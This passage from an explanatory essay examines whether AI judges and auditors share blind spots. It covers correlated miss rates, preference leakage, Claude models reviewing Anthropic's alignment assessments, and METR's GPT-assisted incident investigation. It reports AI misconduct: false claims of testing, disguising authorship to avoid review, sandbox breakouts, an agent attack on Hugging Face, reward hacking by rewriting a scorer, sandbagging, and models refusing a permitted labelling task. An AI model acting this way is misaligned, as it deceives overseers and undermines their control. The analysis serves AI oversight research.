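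Examples from real work suggest the problem hasn't gone away. Anthropic lists several in its card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. In one, Claude reported that it had tested its work from end to end when it hadn't. In another, it announced a security flaw based on a test it never ran. In a third, it tried to pass off its own code as a human's to avoid a second review.

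## Is another copy or a related model an independent check?

A second review adds little if it misses the same violations as the first. An overseer can calculate how much it adds from how often each reviewer misses a violation and how strongly their misses are correlated.

### The chance that both judges miss

Let p and q be the two judges' miss rates, and let ρ (the Greek letter rho) be the correlation between their misses. At ρ = 0, a miss by one judge gives no clue about whether the other missed too. If the miss rates are equal, ρ = 1 means that both judges miss exactly the same violations. The chance that a violation gets past both is

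pq + ρ√(p(1 − p)q(1 − q))

The first term, pq, is the share of violations that two unrelated judges would both let through, and the second term is the extra overlap. The square root is the product of the two judges' standard deviations, which measure how much each judge's result varies from one violation to the next.

If each judge misses 10% of violations, pq is 1% and the square root is 9%:

| Correlation (ρ) | Violations that both miss | Share of the first judge's misses that the second catches |
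|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 90% |
| 0.25 | 3.25% | 67.5% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 45% |
| 1 | 10% | 0% |

A developer who multiplied the two miss rates would report that 1% of violations get through. If the correlation between the misses were 0.5, the true figure would be more than five times as high.

A less accurate judge can therefore be the better one to add. Suppose the first judge misses 10% of violations, and the developer can add either a copy of it (q = 0.1, ρ = 0.5) or an unrelated model that misses 30% (q = 0.3, ρ = 0.1). Adding the copy leaves 5.5% of violations undetected, while adding the unrelated model leaves 4.4%. However, an unrelated model can add more false alarms than a copy would. If either judge can block an action, two unrelated judges that each wrongly flag 1% of acceptable actions will together block about 2% of them, while two copies that raise the same false alarms will block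 fewer.

Correlations are easy to misread when the judges differ in skill. With miss rates of 10% and 30%, ρ can't go above about 0.51, because at that point the weaker judge misses everything the better one misses. A moderate-looking correlation of 0.5 would therefore mean that the weaker judge adds almost nothing.

Adding more copies doesn't solve the problem either. Imagine a model that never recognises one kind of fault, which makes up 5% of violations, and misses about 5.3% of the others at random. One copy misses 10% of all violations, two copies miss about 5.3%, and ten copies still miss 5%.

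### Measuring the overlap

To estimate ρ, a developer needs a set of known violations that both judges have assessed. Suppose there are 200:

| | Second judge misses | Second judge catches | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First judge misses | 11 | 9 | 20 |
| First judge catches | 9 | 171 | 180 |
| Total | 20 | 180 | 200 |

Both judges miss 11 in 200, or 5.5%. Rearranging the formula gives ρ = (5.5% − 1%) / 9%, or 0.5.

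This estimate is rough, even with 200 violations, because it depends on the 20 that the first judge missed. The second judge missed 11 of those (55%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 32% to 77%). If both judges' true miss rates are 10%, ρ could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.7. Better judges miss fewer violations, so it takes more violations to test whether they fail together.

The developer also has to find the violations without relying on either judge. If the list contained only violations that at least one judge had flagged, it would omit the 11 that both missed. The estimated correlation would then drop from 0.5 to about −0.05, and the judges would look independent. Developers who compile test cases from their own monitors' output risk making this mistake.

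A high correlation between two judges' misses doesn't show that the judges are too closely related, because some violations are hard for anyone to spot. Comparing them with an unrelated judge on the same cases is more informative. If the correlation is 0.5 for two copies and 0.4 for two unrelated models, replacing one copy with an unrelated model only cuts the joint miss rate from 5.5% to 4.6%.

### Do unrelated models make different mistakes?

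Models from different companies make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one leaderboard's multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models choosing at random among the three wrong answers to a four-option question would agree a third of the time. Sharing a developer or an architecture made models' errors more alike, but larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they shared neither.

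Goel and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. They needed a measure that didn't treat two good models as similar just because both were usually right. Their measure is called CAPA, for chance adjusted probabilistic agreement. In its simplest form, it is

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

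Expected agreement is how often two models with the same accuracies would agree if their errors were unrelated. For example, if two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly, by chance they would both be right 64% of the time and pick the same wrong answer about 1.3% of the time, so their expected agreement is 65.3%. If they actually agree on 80% of the questions, their CAPA is 0.42. The full measure uses the probability each model gives to every option, instead of only its first choice.

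Goel and colleagues found that models' errors became more alike as the models became more capable, which is a problem for using one strong model to check another. They also found that judge models tend to favour models whose errors resemble their own, so self-preference seems to extend to similar models. According to The Decoder, the researchers say their similarity metric needs more work before it can cover free-text answers. Most safety reviews involve free text, so these results are only indirect evidence of how often two reviewers would approve the same dangerous command.

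A comment on the Effective Altruism Forum's post about *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* attributes this favouritism to how a model judges an answer. The model in effect answers the question itself and compares the results, so it accepts mistakes it would have made, as a person might when marking their own exam a week later.

Another company's model can still be useful as a second judge. Pombal and colleagues' panel of five model families greatly reduced GPT-5's bias towards its own faulty code, though it did not remove it. But the fact that a judge comes from a different company isn't enough to show that its errors are unrelated to those of the model it checks. Developers would have to measure the overlap on the kind of work they want checked.

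### When the judge taught the model

Models can also be related through their training data, because many developers train a new model partly on text that an older model wrote. Preference leakage is a judge's tendency to favour a model that learned from it or from one of its relatives. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) introduced the term and considered three relationships between the judge and the model that writes the training data: they are the same model, one descends from the other, or they belong to the same family.

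Researchers trained smaller models on answers from different larger ones, then used the larger models as judges. The judges tended to favour their own students. They were also poor at recognising their students' answers, so hiding who wrote an answer would probably not remove the bias. A student seems to pick up habits of style or content that its teacher favours when judging.

Anthropic uses existing Claude models to generate training data for later ones, and also to monitor agents and assess the alignment of newly trained models. If an older Claude model misjudges what counts as careful behaviour, a newer model could learn the same error from the training data, and the older model could then miss it in the assessment.

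However, favouritism within a family can be small. In the November 2026 study of trained characters, Garg found that a judge's character shifted its scores on identical stories, but judges favoured stories from their own character or model family only slightly.

It is less reassuring for safety checks, because favouritism and correlated errors are different problems. Two judges could be fair to every model family and still overlook the same security hole. Some studies suggest that a model's close relatives are best placed to interpret it, as Li and colleagues found when they asked Llama models to describe each other's internal features. If so, Garg points out, the monitor best able to interpret a model may also miss the same problems that the model misses.

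### Claude reviews the assessment of Claude

Before releasing a model, Anthropic publishes a system card that includes an alignment assessment, which looks for behaviour such as deception, sabotage and evading oversight. The company now has another Claude model review a near-final draft of that assessment and prints the review in the card.

Claude Mythos Preview reviewed the draft assessment of Claude Opus 4.8 in May 2026. Anthropic gave the reviewer access to many internal Slack channels, which held most of the staff's discussion of the assessment, and let it send other agents to investigate particular points. Anthropic asked it whether the draft misrepresented anything important or left out any of the staff's serious concerns. The published version could not include commercially sensitive information or claims that Anthropic had not substantiated.

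Mythos Preview called the draft "broadly accurate" and found no false statements or signs of bad faith, but it named three gaps:

- The draft concluded that the model's speculation about graders had not affected its outward behaviour, without making clear enough that no evaluation specifically tested whether the model was gaming its training.
- Staff had discussed a pattern in which the model stopped work early and presented this as a matter of principle. There was reported evidence from its internal activity that it was aware of taking a shortcut, and the draft did not clearly connect the two.
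- The draft made a claim about transcripts from late in training, and Mythos Preview recommended confirming that somebody had checked it on the version Anthropic was about to ship.

Anthropic considered the review broadly reasonable and agreed that it would ideally have better measurements of training-gaming.

The company also had to tell Mythos Preview not to read earlier reviews. Without that instruction, it had found its own review of the Opus 4.7 assessment and written a very similar one. An outsider might have taken the two favourable reviews as separate judgments, although the second was largely a copy of the first. A fresh context alone did not prevent this, because the reviewer could still find and read its old review. The instruction is a fairly weak remedy, since it works only if the reviewer obeys it. Removing the old reviews from the channels it can search would be safer.

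Claude Mythos 5 reviewed the assessment for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic published in September. It called the draft "accurate and unusually candid" and reported that the figures it spot-checked matched the underlying data. Its reservations were about what Anthropic had chosen to report. Staff had grouped one incident from outside testing with two similar observations that the card covered only in aggregate. The draft also omitted one borderline result within the range of noise and left some known gaps out of its list of blind spots, such as thin coverage of certain rare but serious behaviours.

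Anthropic replied that it needed outside parties' permission to describe the other two observations, and that it considered them less concerning than the incident it reported. It said it had left out the borderline result because it was within noise. It also argued that some behaviours are too rare for any feasible number of tests to characterise well.

These reviews are useful because Mythos 5 found omissions that only a reviewer with access to Anthropic's internal discussions could have found, and Anthropic published them. The specific criticisms are better evidence than the overall verdicts, because a reviewer that approved every draft would also have called both of these drafts accurate.

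But the reviewer checked whether the draft matched what Anthropic's staff believed, not whether those beliefs were correct. If everyone at the company had overlooked a dangerous behaviour, the draft would still match the internal discussion. Anthropic also chose the reviewer, wrote its instructions and decided what it could see. Anthropic could test the reviewer by deliberately leaving things out of a draft, such as a result that had worried staff, and counting how many of the omissions the reviewer found.

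### What if every evaluator is a Claude model?

Claude models also assess other Claude models outside the review. For Opus 4.8, Anthropic sampled several hundred thousand transcripts from training and used tools based on Opus 4.7 to summarise them and rate how concerning they were. For Mythos 5.1, Opus 4.8 judged which training transcripts showed the model reasoning about a grader. If all these models share an assumption about what counts as suspicious, their agreement may show only that they had similar training. For instance, if Opus 4.7 leaves a subtle kind of cheating out of its summary, a later judge that reads only the summary can't detect it.

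The cards partly address this concern. The reviewer is always a different model from the one under assessment, as stated in Mythos 5's own review, but it is still related because the same company made it. Anthropic's researchers also read hundreds of transcripts, and the company brings in outside testers, including the UK AI Security Institute for Opus 4.8 and METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, for Mythos 5.1.

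Anthropic continues to test whether models are lenient towards transcripts with Claude's name on them. Mythos 5.1 was the first model since Opus 4.7 to show slight leniency. This leniency matters if Mythos 5.1 is used to review a later model.

The Fable 5.1 card contains better evidence that outside evaluators help. Anthropic acknowledges that they, not its own alignment tests, caught several recent incidents. In one, a partner noticed that Fable 5.1 had read files outside its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. This happened in one of thousands of trials, and Anthropic rated it low severity. The partner then searched its older records and found that the previous model, Fable 5, had done the same thing on the same test.

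The incident took place on the partner's system, so Anthropic's tests could not have detected it. The partner also overlooked the first case until it knew what to look for. It would therefore be wrong to blame blind spots shared by Claude judges. Outsiders probably helped here mainly because they ran different tests. A developer can partly create this kind of independence by having separate teams design separate tests, even if the same model grades them all.

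Anthropic has also tested an assessment on models with known faults. A person working with an automated auditing agent identified three models that were overtly trying to sabotage their work, and did not flag two harmless ones. This is the right kind of test, but it is small, and a method that catches only 37% of saboteurs would still catch all three about 5% of the time. The saboteurs were also overt, so the result is little evidence about detecting subtle ones, and it doesn't show how well the agent would have done alone.

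### AI agents as investigators

An investigation in the summer of 2026 showed how a related model performs as an analyst on a real case. OpenAI invited two METR staff members and a Redwood Research researcher to examine an incident in which its agents attacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and data. The investigators had six days on site and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long.

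The investigators therefore had agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, do most of the reading. About 5% of the agents under investigation were also GPT-5.6 Sol, and nearly all the others were an unreleased OpenAI model. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) calls its analysts "often-unreliable" and gives three reasons for caution.

The analysts made mistakes that the investigators didn't notice for some time. One analyst missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. The investigators tried to check samples of the work, but the analysts had produced well over a thousand pages, and individual messages and reasoning were hard to interpret without a lot of context. The investigators expect that other errors remain.

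The analysts also often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about without questioning it. In one case, an agent had disguised a malicious action as something harmless, and the analyst didn't make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked a second analyst to review the case, it suggested that the first had, if anything, overstated the problem, partly because other agents had approved the action. The second assessment was less accurate than the first, so an investigator who counted the two lenient reports as confirmation would have become more confident in a wrong conclusion.

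The third reason is that the analysts might have lied. METR found no specific case of this, but was not confident it would have detected one. GPT-5.6 Sol had cooperated with other agents during the incident, and METR worried that reading about that cooperation could make an analyst more likely to join in.

METR didn't compare its analysts with another company's model, so we can't tell whether the family relationship caused the lenient reports. Any model might come to accept an agent's excuses after reading a very long transcript full of them. Removing the agent's own messages, as Anthropic does for its auto mode classifier, would protect against this, but an investigator who wants to know why agents acted as they did needs to read their reasoning.

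METR thinks a reasonable human researcher with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the analysts' errors. But people could not have read everything in the time available, so the realistic alternative was a much less complete investigation. Better prompts helped somewhat.

METR was only partly independent of OpenAI. It took no payment, which removed the conflict that had corrupted the auditors in Gujarat, but it accepted about $400,000 in free computing credits. OpenAI supplied the data and could remove non-public information from the published report. METR acknowledges that it made some drafting and redaction decisions partly to avoid discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future, but it stands by its conclusions.

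### How well do AI auditors detect misconduct?

We can't calculate a miss rate from METR's experience, because nobody knows everything that was in the transcripts. In *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, Hall and Thompson (2026) used an older METR dataset in which people had already labelled the misconduct. The logs came from agents working on difficult software and research tasks. The auditors were GPT-5, GPT-5 nano, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

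The strongest auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking and around 80% of the sandbagging (deliberately doing badly to hide an ability) at a false-positive rate of 5%. In one case, OpenAI's o3 had rewritten the function that scored its work so that its work always passed. Every auditor flagged it, though o3 had described the trick in its reasoning, which must have made it easier to catch.

The sandbagging result is probably weaker evidence about real agents, because researchers typically produced those cases by telling a model to sabotage its task and then deleting the instruction from its written reasoning. A model that sandbagged for its own reasons might leave different or fewer traces.

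Two newer models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, refused to label the logs. Hall and Thompson think a different prompt might have avoided this, but they kept close to METR's original wording so the results would be comparable. A plan to have several companies' models check each other has to allow for such refusals.

Hall and Thompson conclude that AI auditors aren't yet suitable where it is very important to catch nearly every case, because lowering the threshold produces too many false alarms. They are more optimistic about using auditors to estimate how common misconduct is. Such an estimate doesn't require every verdict to be right. If an auditor flags a share F of all logs, catches a share d of the bad ones and wrongly flags a share f of the good ones, the true share of bad logs is

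(F − f) / (d − f)

Suppose an auditor flags 7% of logs, with a detection rate d of 80% and a false-positive rate f of 5%. The estimated rate of misconduct is (7 − 5) / (80 − 5), or about 2.7%, even though most of the individual flags are wrong. When misconduct is rare, this estimate is very sensitive to f. If f were actually 6% on these logs, the estimate would be about 1.4%, or about half as much. An overseer would therefore need people to check a random sample of logs from the same kind of work, instead of relying on rates from an old dataset.

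Hall and Thompson have begun to study whether a model can faithfully audit another model from the same company. Their current data could also help measure correlated errors, since it combines human labels with auditors from three companies. The answer would matter most for sandbagging. If two auditors each miss 20% of cases and their misses have a correlation of 0.5, both will miss 12% of cases.
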